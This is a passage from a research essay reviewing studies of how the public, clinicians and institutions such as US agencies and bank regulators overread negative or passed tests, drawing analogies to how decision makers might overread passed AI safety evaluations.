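Nearly half of the people who saw only the result took it as certain. Among people who saw the NHS message, adding one sentence cut that share from 28% to 10%. Part of the improvement across messages may come from people matching words, because the correct answer closely resembles a sentence in three of the messages. Word matching cannot explain the effect of the added sentence, since the NHS message already contained the matching words without it. The pattern also appears outside COVID-19 testing. Batteux and colleagues cite research on cervical screening in which 43%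 of people believed that a normal smear test meant they definitely did not have cancer.

These participants read too much into the result, but only slightly. In the infographic's hypothetical example, 1% of the people tested were infected, and the test had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 10,000 people, 100 would be infected, and the test would miss 50 of them. Of the 9,900 others, 9,801 would test negative. The risk of infection after a negative test is therefore 50 out of 9,851, or about 0.5%. A person who concluded "I am not infectious" understated the risk by half a percentage point, and would have understated it by only one point without taking any test.

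For a government that tests a million people, this small risk still means that about 5,000 infected people receive a negative result. The same conclusion would be a serious mistake for someone who was much more likely to be infected. If John, whose prior was 50%, had taken this test, his residual risk after a negative result would have been 34%. The trial can't show whether people who felt certain at a prior of 1% would also feel certain at 50%. If they did, they would be making the same mistake as an evaluator who applies a habit formed on weak AI models to a much stronger one.

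The messages had no detectable effect on what people intended to do. Participants rated their likelihood of taking precautions such as social distancing at 6.4 out of 7 on average, and those who thought there was no risk gave almost the same ratings as those who understood the risk correctly. England was in its third national lockdown at the time, which left little room for differences. The extra sentence about residual risk did not significantly reduce how accurate people thought the test was or how willing they were to take another.

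### Names, and what people mean by "no risk"

A test's name can also make people feel more certain. Waller, Rubin and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunity Passports’ for SARS-CoV-2*, studied antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection. A positive result on these tests suggests some protection, so it corresponds to a pass on an AI safety test. The 1,204 UK adults in the trial each read a short description of a positive result, which called the test either an "Immunity" test or an "Antibody" test and called the result a passport, a certificate or simply a test. Every version stated that no test is 100% effective and that the result meant a lower risk of catching the virus.

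Among those who read "Immunity", 19.1% thought the result meant no risk of future infection, compared with 9.8% of those who read "Antibody". Calling the result a passport or a certificate made no significant difference. Unlike "antibody", which describes what the test measures, "immunity" describes the conclusion that people hope to draw from it. A developer that reports a "safety evaluation" might similarly leave readers more falsely certain than one that reports a score on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody in this trial judged an AI test.

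The answers can't be checked against a correct probability, because nobody knew in 2020 how much protection antibodies gave. People who answered "no risk" still read too much into the result, because that answer contradicted the description they had just read. But many of them apparently didn't mean it literally. When Waller and colleagues asked for a number between 0% and 100%, the median answer among people who had chosen "no risk" was 12.5%, and only 5% of all participants answered 0%. The large share of answers expressing certainty in the lateral flow trial may therefore exaggerate how many people believed infection was impossible.

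The name affected numerical answers in much the same way as the UK web page did. It had no significant effect on the average estimate, but 7% of the people who read "Immunity" (42 of 601) answered exactly 0%, compared with 3% of those who read "Antibody" (18 of 603). The researchers did not test this difference because they considered answers of 0% too rare to analyse.

Participants who thought they had no risk had more than twice the odds of intending to wash their hands less often, but they were not significantly more willing to have physical contact with others. The link with handwashing is a correlation, and the names themselves had no significant effect on either intention.

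### Instructions that made the reading worse

A US trial produced much larger differences. Woloshin, Dewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing How Consumers Interpret and Act on Results*, recruited 360 adults online in April 2021 and analysed the answers of 338, excluding those who finished too quickly. Participants imagined being Jamie, an unvaccinated 45-year-old who had taken a rapid home test. In three of the four scenarios, Jamie was at high risk, with symptoms, recent close contact with an infected person, or both. In the fourth, Jamie had neither.

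One group read the instructions that came with the test, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized. A second group read instructions of similar length that the researchers had redesigned to compare the possible situations clearly, and a third read none. At the time, official US advice was to quarantine after a negative result in all three high-risk scenarios. The researchers counted participants as following this advice only if they would stay at home without exception and avoid even the people they lived with.

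| Instructions | Failed to quarantine, all high-risk scenarios | Failed to quarantine, symptoms and contact | Median estimate of infection, symptoms and contact | Quarantined needlessly, low-risk scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized | 33% | 36% | 20% | 31% |
| None | 24% | 21% | 60% | 10% |
| Redesigned | 14% | 4% | 85% | 22% |

After a positive result, 95% of participants chose to quarantine, whichever instructions they had read. After a negative result, those with the authorized instructions did worse than those with none, although the difference could be due to chance. The difference between the authorized and the redesigned instructions was statistically significant. In the riskiest scenario, 61% of the people with the authorized instructions thought Jamie was unlikely to be infected or definitely not infected, compared with none of those with the redesigned instructions. Each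 of these groups had only 28 people.

Woloshin and colleagues conclude that many users will be falsely reassured by a negative result. The estimates are consistent with this conclusion but don't prove it, because the trial sets no exact correct probability. Suppose the test caught 70% of infections and never gave a false positive. An estimate of 20% after a negative result would then be correct if Jamie had a 45% chance of being infected before the test. An estimate of 60% would require a prior chance of 83%, and an estimate of 85% would require 95%. Rapid tests are less sensitive than this, and at a sensitivity of 50% the required prior chances fall to 33%, 75% and 92%. Unless Jamie was almost certainly infected before the test, the people who read the redesigned instructions gave the negative result too little weight, even though they were the most likely to do what the authorities recommended.

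The choice to quarantine also doesn't show whether someone understood the result, since they could correctly believe that Jamie had a 20% chance of being infected and still choose not to avoid their own family. The redesigned instructions also included the official advice on when to quarantine, so the trial partly measured whether people would repeat advice still on their screen. The differences between the groups became smaller when the researchers counted everyone who would stay at home, including those who would mix with their household.

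The low-risk scenario suggests that the authorized instructions confused people in general rather than only reassuring them. Of those who read these instructions, 31% would have quarantined unnecessarily, compared with 10% of those who read nothing, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants took some account of the prior, although Woloshin and colleagues describe the failures to quarantine as a case of ignoring it. Across all three groups, the median estimate after a negative result was 70% for symptoms with contact, 37% for symptoms alone, 32% for contact alone and 9% for neither. The authorized instructions seem to have weakened a sense of risk that people would otherwise have had.

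Readers did not notice that these instructions served them badly. About four in five found each set easy to read, and about nine in ten thought it helped them know what to do after a negative result. Asking readers whether a report is clear therefore does not show whether they understood it. The FDA requires manufacturers to provide evidence that a test works, but at the time of the trial it did not require evidence that people could interpret the instructions correctly.

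### Error rates and graphics

Two of the trials tried stating the miss rate as a remedy. In the lateral flow trial, people who saw an infographic showing that the test caught only half of infections rated the test as more accurate (5.95 out of 7) than people who read the same words without the graphic (5.61) or saw only the result (5.71). Batteux and colleagues suggest that people may associate numbers with accuracy, much as irrelevant neuroscience makes a psychological explanation more convincing.

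Another explanation is that the participants read the graphic correctly. When only 1% of people are infected, a test with these error rates gives the right result 98.5% of the time, so someone who takes accuracy to mean the share of correct results would be right to rate it highly. But overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a test detects infection, because a test that reported everyone as uninfected would be right 99% of the time. Developers of AI tests could make their tests look similarly reliable by reporting overall accuracy on a collection of mostly harmless models.

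In *Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests*, Li, Kalra and colleagues (2024) gave 226 Australian adults, recruited in December 2022, different information about the same test. One group read the manufacturer's figures, including a sensitivity of 97.1%. Another saw simple text and graphics based on an independent study of people testing themselves, which found a sensitivity of 52%. A third group received no error rates. All participants then imagined a series of situations, including one in which they had tested negative but had a sore throat and a runny nose after a dinner party where three people had been infected.

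The researchers assumed a prior of 50% for this situation. With a specificity of about 99%, the residual risk after a negative result is about 3% for someone who believes the manufacturer's sensitivity and about 33% for someone who believes the independent figure. (The paper gives 25% for the second case, which does not match its stated inputs.) The two groups should therefore have given very different estimates of their chance of being infectious, but the estimates were similar in all three groups.

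Their plans did not vary in line with the figures either. After the dinner party, 63% of those who had read the independent figure would have stayed at home, compared with 59% of those who had read the manufacturer's and 49% of those who had read neither. These differences could all have been due to chance. With about 75 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, but it was less likely to miss a difference as large as the one between 3% and 33%.

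Most participants could remember the sensitivity they had read, including 72% of those who saw the lower figure. Fewer understood what it meant, with 64% of that group able to work out how many infected people would test positive, compared with 50% of those who had read the manufacturer's information. People who understand a sensitivity must still combine it with a prior, and Massey and Wu's experiments suggest that they would give the sensitivity too little weight. If someone measured the miss rate of an AI test, publishing it might change few readers' minds unless the report also explained what a pass implied for the model tested.

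### When the minority matters more than the average

In these trials, wording most consistently changed how many people felt certain. The UK web page and the name "Immunity" both did this without measurably changing the average estimate. The home-test instructions also changed the typical estimate, but they included advice on what to do, and participants may have inferred the risk from that advice.

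Even if people are too cautious on average, those who are wrongly confident in a negative result can still infect others. By the benchmark, about 240 of every 1,000 people in John's position who test negative are infected. If these 240 people judged their own cases as participants judged John's, about 42 would firmly reject isolation after reading the UK page, compared with about nine after reading New Zealand's.

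Education helps people avoid some ways of reading too much into a negative test, but perhaps not all. In the lateral flow trial, the odds of understanding the residual risk were about five times as high for people with a postgraduate degree as for those whose education ended with school exams at 16. But Recchia and colleagues found that people who were better with numbers put slightly more trust in test results, whether positive or negative. The officials and executives who read AI evaluations are mostly well educated, so they may be less likely than the average member of the public to take a pass as proof of safety, but may still give it more weight.

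If a minority of decision makers treat a pass as proof of safety, their influence also depends on how the group makes its decision. A committee that averages its members' estimates would dilute the view of one such person, and it might still be too cautious if the other members gave the pass too little weight. If that one person can approve a model's release alone, the others' caution makes no difference.

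## Surveys of clinicians and studies of patients after negative results

Doctors learn about sensitivity and specificity in medical school and interpret test results throughout their careers. If training and practice prevented misreading, the public's mistakes with imaginary COVID-19 tests would be a poor guide to how specialists read AI evaluations. In the best survey on this question, the typical clinician gave most negative results about the right weight, but individual clinicians differed widely, and experience did not reliably make them more accurate.

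### How clinicians read four common tests

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners between June 2018 and November 2019 for *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. The group included 290 residents (doctors still in specialist training) and 202 attending physicians (who have finished it). The rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read four short cases and estimated the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. In one case, a 35-year-old smoker with a cough, fever and worsening breathlessness might have had pneumonia. In another, a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors for breast cancer came for her annual visit.

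The clinicians did not see the tests' error rates, so they had to rely on their own impressions, as readers of most AI evaluations must. But for the medical tests, researchers had measured the error rates, and a panel of physicians could work out the correct answers from the published evidence.

Morgan and colleagues then inferred how much weight each person gave a negative result by dividing the person's odds of disease after the result by their odds before it. Someone who went from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to 50% (odds of 1 to 1) had in effect applied a likelihood ratio of 0.25. The researchers changed answers of 0% to 0.1% and answers of 100% to 99.9% so they could calculate a ratio for everyone.

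| Negative result | Ratio supported by the evidence | Median ratio, all clinicians | Most reassured quarter of residents | Most reassured quarter of attendings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray for pneumonia | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.12 or less | 0.06 or less |
| Mammogram for breast cancer | 0.05 to 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.47 or less | 0.44 or less |
| Exercise stress test for poor blood supply to the heart | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.17 or less | 0.11 or less |
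| Urine culture for urinary tract infection | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 or less | 0.01 or less |

A lower ratio means the result reassured the clinician more. The median ratio matched the evidence for three of the tests. For mammography it was 1.0, so a negative mammogram did not lower the typical estimate. Rounding may explain part of this, because someone who starts at 1% and answers in whole percentages can only stay at 1% or drop to 0%.

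Clinicians interpreted one of the two negative results, a mammogram and a urine culture, correctly and ignored the other, even though they are similarly strong evidence. People who responded like the players in the card experiment would have given both slightly too little weight. The clinicians seem to have been influenced more by what they had learned about each test than by a general tendency to overreact or underreact. If so, skill with familiar tests may not carry over to a new one.

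Many individual clinicians did overread negative results. The most reassured quarter of attendings treated a negative chest X-ray as if it cut the odds of pneumonia to a seventeenth or less of their earlier value, when the evidence supports a cut to a third. The median attending cut the odds to 0.21 of their earlier value, so more than half overread the X-ray at least slightly. With the stress test, the most reassured quarter cut the odds to a ninth or less, when the evidence supports a cut to about half. Mammography was the only test whose negative result was overread by fewer than a quarter of each group.

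These ratios exaggerate how many clinicians habitually overread tests. Each ratio is calculated from two rough guesses, and errors in either guess spread the ratios in both directions. At least a quarter of each group thought that a negative stress test left the chance of disease unchanged or even raised it. We also can't tell from the quartiles whether the same people overread every test. For the urine culture, the lowest ratios depend on how the researchers treated answers of 0%. A clinician who went from 20% to 0% received a ratio of 0.004, but it would have been 0.02 if the researchers had read 0% as 0.5%. Whether a doctor misreads a result out of habit or by chance makes little difference to the patient.

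### Why estimates were too high even after a negative result

Many clinicians read too much into negative results, but very few ended up underestimating the chance of disease, because most had started with estimates that were far too high.

| Disease | Median estimate before the test | Evidence | Median estimate after a negative result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25 to 42% | 50% | 10 to 19% |
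| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2 to 0.3% | 5% | below 0.05% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 10% | 1 to 4.4% | 5% | 0.43 to 2.5% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0 to 1% | 5% | 0 to 0.11% |

A clinician who put the chance of pneumonia at 80% and then gave the X-ray the right weight would have ended at 57%, so the median answer of 50% was too high only because the starting estimate was too high. At least three quarters of attendings put the chance of pneumonia after a negative X-ray at 20% or more, so even most of those who gave the X-ray too much weight still overestimated the chance of disease. With the urine culture, starting too high and giving the result too much weight could cancel out. Clinicians who lowered their estimate from 20% to 0% gave the result too much weight, but 0% was almost exactly right because the patient was very unlikely to have an infection even before the test.

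Morgan and colleagues suggest that doctors may overestimate disease because they remember unusual cases and missed diagnoses. Many respondents also worked in academic medicine, where patients are often sicker. People who evaluate AI models have no comparable memories of catastrophes that a test missed, and most models they have seen did little harm. If this makes them underestimate the risk before testing, reading too much into a pass would add to the error instead of offsetting it.

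The survey also asked about a made-up test for a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a stated sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 95%. The correct risk after a negative result was 0%, because the test catches every case. The median answer was 5%, which is 50 times the risk before the test. Many respondents may have given the share of healthy people who test positive, which is also 5%. Clinicians did better on three familiar tests, for which the survey gave no error rates, than on this unfamiliar one. This is discouraging for AI evaluations, which are unfamiliar to most of the officials and executives who read them.

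The survey's 76% response rate strengthens it as evidence about experts, because it did not attract only people interested in probability. But nobody's health depended on the answers, and respondents could not look anything up. They also had to state a prior before interpreting the result, which doctors may not do in practice. One participant objected that doctors do not practise medicine by estimating probabilities.

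### Whether experience helps

The residents in this survey had practised for a median of 1.5 years and the other clinicians for 11 years, yet their ratios were similar. For the chest X-ray, the attendings' median of 0.21 was further from the evidence than the residents' 0.35.

Older research rarely covered negative results. Whiting and colleagues reviewed 24 studies, published up to September 2013, of how health professionals understand test accuracy. Participants interpreted only a positive result in 14 of the studies, both kinds of result in five, and only a negative result in one. In that one study, 56% of the doctors thought disease was more likely after the negative result than before it, which is an even larger error than underreading the result. The five studies of both kinds of result disagreed. In one, participants overestimated the probability of disease after a positive result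 but were correct after a negative one. In another, they reasoned correctly only about the positive result.

Experience had mixed effects in these studies too. Two found no difference between medical students and qualified doctors. In the study where most doctors moved their estimates in the wrong direction, 29% of newly qualified doctors estimated the probability accurately, compared with 15% of more experienced ones. Research experience improved estimates in two studies. The technical staff who run AI evaluations might therefore interpret the results better than the managers who act on them, although most of the evidence concerns positive results.

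Experience may not help, in part because doctors often don't find out which negative results were wrong. When a test misses a cancer, the patient may go to a different doctor months later. Evaluators of AI models get even less feedback, since they may never learn that a model they passed was dangerous.

Professionals can also think they understand a test better than they do. In one study that Whiting and colleagues describe, 13 of 50 general practitioners (GPs) said they understood sensitivity, specificity and related measures, but only one could define any of them when interviewed. The format of the numbers seems to matter more than seniority. In one randomized trial, 23% of participants estimated the probability correctly when they saw error rates as percentages. The share rose to 48% when they saw counts of people, as in "eight of the ten women with cancer test positive", and to 73% when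 they saw counts and a diagram.

### What people think a negative screening result means

Surveys of clinicians ask experts about invented patients. Studies of people who have received a real result involve personal stakes, but these people are not experts, and researchers seldom ask them for a probability.

Two interview studies concern a UK screening programme in which people post stool samples to a laboratory to be checked for hidden blood. In pilot programmes, 30 to 50% of bowel cancers in screened people were diagnosed after a negative result, either because the test missed them or because they developed later.

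Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result and potential impact*, held six focus groups with 35 people who had recently tested negative. Some knew that they could still have cancer. In three of the groups, people compared the result to the UK's annual vehicle inspection, which shows only that a car was roadworthy on the day. Others were surprised to learn that a negative result was no guarantee, although their result letters had contained a warning. Several who had been screened for years no longer always read the letters. When the researchers asked why the test might be wrong, people usually blamed human error and rarely mentioned that some cancers don't bleed enough for the test to detect. Someone who thinks this way would expect a carefully run test to miss almost nothing. Readers of an AI evaluation could make the same mistake if they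 judge it by the evaluators' competence and overlook what its tasks cannot reveal.

In *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal*, Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2018) interviewed 26 people who were diagnosed with bowel cancer after a negative screening result. The patients had taken the result as an "all clear" and had seldom questioned its reliability. When symptoms appeared, most did not suspect cancer or think about the test, and they believed they had gone to their GP promptly. A smaller group did remember the result, and some of them played down their symptoms because of it or used it as an excuse to put off an appointment. But one man went to his GP quickly because he remembered the leaflet's advice about bleeding.

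For a person without symptoms, "all clear" was a reasonable summary of a negative result. About 2% of people tested positive, and fewer than a tenth of those had cancer, so the test found cancer in at most 0.2% of people screened. If up to half of all cancers were found only after a negative result, at most about one in 500 people with a negative result had a cancer that the test had missed or that soon developed.

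Some people later made the mistake of applying the old result to new symptoms. Suppose a person's symptoms imply a 5% chance of bowel cancer. If the test misses half of cancers and 98% of healthy people test negative, a negative result lowers that chance only to 2.6%. An older result justifies even less reassurance, because the cancer may have grown since. An AI developer could make the same mistake by dismissing troubling incidents after release because the model had passed its tests beforehand.

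The two studies support only modest claims about how common this is. About half of the invited cancer patients agreed to an interview, and they recalled their decisions after a diagnosis that may have changed how they saw those decisions. That study included only people whose cancer appeared after a negative result, so it left out the many people whom the result had rightly reassured. The focus groups included such people, but they could only predict how they would react to symptoms. They tended to think a negative result would cause more delay in other people than in themselves.

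### Delay after a missed diagnosis

There is more research on whether a negative result makes people slower to seek help. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of people whose doctors had investigated their symptoms and told them they did not have cancer. Many patients later blamed this reassurance for delays of months or years. In one survey of about 3,000 women with breast symptoms, the most common reason for not seeing a doctor about a lump was having seen a doctor about it before. Among 242 patients with bowel cancer, diagnosis took 10.2 months for those first given a different diagnosis and 2.4 months for the others.

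That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because an incorrect first diagnosis delays the correct one even if the patient returns promptly. The review's evidence is also mostly retrospective. Its studies had a median of 45 participants, and few had control groups. *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis*, a later interview study by the same group, reports that some patients thought they should disregard what they felt because they trusted the test or the doctor.

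Evidence on screening is weaker still. Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues (2000), in *False-negative results in screening programmes*, identified 420 potentially relevant papers but found that most contained only anecdotes. They concluded that false-negative results might delay the detection of breast and cervical cancer. De Gelder, van As and colleagues (2008), in *Breast cancer screening*, compared breast cancer patients who had taken part in screening with patients who had not. The median time between the first visit to a GP and the first visit to a breast clinic was 7.0 days for screened patients and 6.0 days for the others, and the researchers concluded that false reassurance played at most a minor role. However, this interval begins after a woman has sought help, so it mainly measures how quickly GPs and clinics acted.

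Doctors may also delay after a negative result. *Immunochemical faecal occult blood tests in primary care* (Högberg, Karling and colleagues, 2013) covers all 495 cases of bowel cancer and advanced precancerous growths that doctors found in one Swedish county over five years. GPs had used a stool test on 215 of these patients, and about 26 tested negative, since the test's sensitivity was 88%. *Could it be colorectal cancer?* (Högberg, Samuelsson and colleagues, 2015) reports that studies have linked negative stool tests to a risk of delayed diagnosis. It also reports that some patients with positive tests are not investigated further, and overreading a negative result cannot explain those cases.

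A late diagnosis after a negative result does not prove that anyone misread the test. Suppose that 3% of patients with certain symptoms have bowel cancer, and that a test has 88% sensitivity and 90% specificity. After a negative result, the risk is 0.4%. A doctor who calculated this correctly might still decide to wait and see, and the few patients whose cancer the test missed would be diagnosed late. Any test that influences decisions will cause some harm of this kind when it misses a case, however well people understand it. To prove that doctors read too much into negative results, researchers would have to show that they waited longer than a 0.4% risk justifies. Likewise, an accident after a passed AI test would not prove that the developer had read too much into the pass.

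### Why worry, probability and behaviour can move separately

Trials of reassurance seem to contradict the stories of patients who felt too safe. Rolfe and Burton (2013), in *Reassurance after diagnostic testing with a low pretest probability of serious disease*, combined 14 randomized trials covering 3,828 patients. Each trial compared patients who had a diagnostic test with patients who did not, and eight concerned indigestion. Testing had no clear effect on worry about illness (measured in three trials) or general anxiety (measured in two), and it did not make symptoms less likely to persist. The only detectable effect was that tested patients had 23% lower odds of a further visit to the doctor, after the researchers excluded trials with outlying results.

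The patients' low risk explains some of this. According to TheNNT's *Diagnostic Testing in Low Pretest Probability Patients for Patient Reassurance*, their chance of serious disease was about 0.5% to 3%, so even a perfect test could lower it by at most three percentage points. A patient who knew that would have had little reason to feel different afterwards. The estimate for worry is also imprecise, compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of worrying to a 39% increase.

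Patients may also keep worrying because they still have symptoms. Petrie and Sherriff (2013), in *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients*, suggest that patients may take a normal result to mean that the doctor has not yet found what is wrong. They recommend explaining before the test what a normal result would mean, while patients are still forming their ideas about the illness, and offering a less serious explanation for the symptoms afterwards.

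People may expect more reassurance from a test than they get. Van Bokhoven, Pleunis-van Empel and colleagues (2006), in *Why do patients want to have their blood tested?*, interviewed 22 Dutch patients who wanted a blood test, most of them before they saw their GP. These patients regarded a normal result as proof of good health and thought tests hardly ever missed a disease. They were a selected group, since only about a quarter of the patients in the waiting rooms wanted a blood test. Even so, their answers suggest that someone can overrate tests in general and still worry after passing one.

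*Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?* (Cooper, Harvie and French, 2017) reviews nine trials that compared people who had received a negative screening result with people who had not been screened. The trials measured several possible signs of false reassurance: how likely people thought they were to get the disease, how much they worried, how healthy they felt, and habits such as smoking and diet. Most differences were small, and few were statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues conclude that false reassurance is not a significant harm of screening, although the trials had a high risk of bias.

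A lack of difference does not show that people read their results correctly. If the test is useful, people whose estimates stay the same after a negative result have given it too little weight. Unchanged habits don't show the same mistake, because a person who learns that they probably don't have heart disease still has good reasons not to smoke. To check whether people read a result correctly, researchers would need to compare their estimates with the risk that remains after a negative result. The clinician survey made this comparison, but most patient studies have not.

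Newer research has begun to examine tests whose reliability is still in doubt. *Perceptions of Multicancer Detection Tests Among Primary Care Physicians and Laypersons* (2024) examined views of blood tests that look for many cancers at once. Some participants expected to feel relieved by a negative result, at least for a while, but others expected little reassurance because they doubted the tests' reliability. The second response fits the laboratory finding that people discount a source when its uncertainty is obvious to them, though the participants were only imagining their results.

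Behaviour can stay the same even when beliefs change. After a negative chest X-ray, 73% of the clinicians surveyed by Morgan and colleagues would still have prescribed antibiotics, compared with nearly all of them after a positive one. The negative result did lower the median estimate of the chance of pneumonia from 80% to 50%, but 50% was still high enough for most of them to treat the patient.

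People can also change their behaviour without changing their beliefs. Renzi and colleagues found some patients who felt too reassured, but also many who stayed away from doctors because they feared looking like hypochondriacs. A doctor had scolded one man with testicular cancer so severely that he waited a long time before seeking help again, although his symptoms continued. Similarly, an engineer who still suspects that a model is dangerous may stop saying so once colleagues can point to a passed safety test, and management may then take the engineer's silence as agreement that the model is safe.

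## Institutions that relied on passed tests

Some organizations have relied on passed tests for years before learning, through heavy losses, what the tests had missed. Their officials made real decisions with high stakes, unlike participants in surveys and online trials. But officials rarely record how probable they think a danger is, so it is harder to tell whether they misread a passed test or had other reasons to act on it.

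### The polygraph in US security screening

A polygraph records bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. US agencies have used it to look for spies among their employees. When the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence, nobody knew how often the polygraph missed spies. The review estimated accuracy from 57 studies, but all of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. In screening, the examiner has no incident to ask about and must use general questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information. The agencies also did not collect the data needed to estimate accuracy from their own programmes.

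To illustrate the problem, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports. The last column follows from the committee's figures.

| Threshold for failing | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who passed is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.02% |
| Lenient | 8 of 10 | 39 | 0.08% |

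Before the test, any one employee had a 0.1% chance of being a spy, and a pass at the lenient threshold reduced that chance by only a fifth. The Energy Department, the Defense Department and the FBI all reported that very few people failed. The agencies had no measured miss rate, but the National Research Council concluded that programmes with so few failures must miss most deceptive people.

Even a rate measured on volunteers in a mock crime might not have applied to spies, who have more reason to learn how to defeat the test. Similarly, the rate at which an AI test finds flaws that researchers planted might not apply to other flaws.

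The committee warned that officials who trusted the polygraph too much might relax other precautions, but it did not measure how often this happened. It also noted that misplaced trust can be useful, because people who believe the machine works may confess or decide not to spy. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe to be one. An agency therefore has reason to praise the polygraph in public, whatever its officials privately think of it.

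Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began giving secrets to Moscow in 1985 and passed polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991. Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames Ignored, Report Says*, citing the Washington Post, reports that a draft report by the CIA's inspector general criticized the polygraph office for passing Ames despite signs that he had lied about his finances. The draft also criticized other officials for not following up on information in 1990 about his lavish spending. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994).

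The test missed Ames twice, but it is unclear whether anyone overread the passes. If investigators had put the chance that he was a spy at 10% because of his spending, a pass would have lowered it to 8.2% at the lenient threshold in the table and 2.6% at the strict one. Either figure would have justified checking his bank accounts, so an investigator who dropped the matter because of the pass would have overread it. However, officials were already neglecting his spending in 1990, before the second test, and may just have been inattentive.

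The Energy Department stopped using the polygraph for general screening in October 2006, four years after the scientific criticism (Cumming, 2007, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*).

### Twenty-four passes for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that buy or guarantee US home mortgages. From 2002, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), ran a stress test on them every quarter. A stress test calculates whether a firm has enough capital to absorb its losses in an imagined crisis. According to *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015), experts praised OFHEO's test as "state of the art". Three economists concluded in a paper for the series *Fannie Mae Papers* that the risk of insolvency for a company that met the standard was "effectively zero".

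Both companies passed in all 24 quarters. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

OFHEO built its model of mortgage defaults from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted. The crisis simulated in the test was also too mild. House prices fell by 11% from peak to trough in the test, compared with 18% in reality. In the test, they rose slightly over the first ten quarters, when new loans are increasingly likely to default.

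Frame and colleagues reran the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business, to see when better versions would have given a warning. They compared the estimated losses with the capital the law required for such guarantees, which was 0.45% of the loans.

| Default model | House prices in the test | Estimated losses exceed required capital |
|---|---|---|
| Original | OFHEO's scenario | Third quarter of 2008 |
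| Updated every quarter | OFHEO's scenario | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated, with further data such as credit scores | OFHEO's scenario | Second quarter of 2007 |
| Updated, with further data | Actual fall after 2006 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The last row depends on house prices that nobody knew in advance. The row above it is a fairer comparison and shows that OFHEO could have had more than a year's warning.

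Even the best version of the test gave no warning until the housing market was turning, because it covered only loans the companies already held. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. A pass in 2005 therefore meant only that the existing loans could survive a crisis, and reading it as a forecast of the companies' health went beyond what OFHEO had tested. OFHEO left out future loans because it would have had to guess their amount and riskiness. A government review in 2002 advised against trying.

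Every quarterly test used the same model, which missed the same problems each time, so repeated passes added little evidence. The same is true of repeated runs of one AI test.

Between 2003 and 2007 the test never required Freddie Mac to hold more than 2% of its assets as capital, while a separate legal minimum required 3% to 4.5%, so the passes did not directly lower the companies' capital. The test did harm by failing to give a warning that might have led OFHEO to demand more capital.

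Frame and colleagues doubt that ignorance explains why OFHEO did not change the model. The law required the test to be specific enough for others to reproduce, so OFHEO published every equation and could change one only through a formal public process. Congress set OFHEO's budget each year, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. In 2005, while OFHEO was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial budget authorization required that its director be replaced before it could receive any money. Publishing the equations also allowed the companies to take risks that the model did not capture.

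### European banks that passed shortly before rescue

In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published stress tests of 91 banks. CEBS (2010) said the tests aimed to provide "policy information" on how well the banking system could withstand shocks. Investors feared that Greece or another government would default on its debt, but the tests included no such default. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) explains that banks had to mark down only the government bonds they held for trading. They held far more outside their trading accounts. A bank could therefore pass no matter how badly a default would have hurt it.

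Seven banks failed the stress tests. Allied Irish Banks passed with €352 million more capital than it needed, according to The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests*. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that this pass assumed the bank would succeed in a plan to raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year, a condition that anyone who read only the verdict would have missed. If the plan had fallen short by 5%, the bank would have failed the test.

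Ireland asked for an international bailout that November. Allied Irish and Bank of Ireland had both passed their tests. Two of the tested Irish banks turned out to need large sums, and the Irish government later supplied most of the money.

Supervisors made the test harder in 2011 by assuming a deeper recession, requiring banks to allow for losses on all their government bonds, and using a stricter definition of capital. Eight of 90 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed in July and needed a government rescue in October. The test had ranked Dexia among Europe's safest banks, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Better Markets' *Dexia poses setback for EBA stress tests* (2011).

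*Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* (Acharya, Engle and Pierret, 2014) explains how this could happen. The test compared a bank's capital with its *risk-weighted assets*, in which assets that regulators consider safe count for less. Banking rules allowed banks to give European government debt a weight of zero. Risky government bonds made up almost a third of Dexia's balance sheet, and the bank had bought them largely with short-term loans. An alternative test based on share prices ranked Dexia among the riskiest banks.

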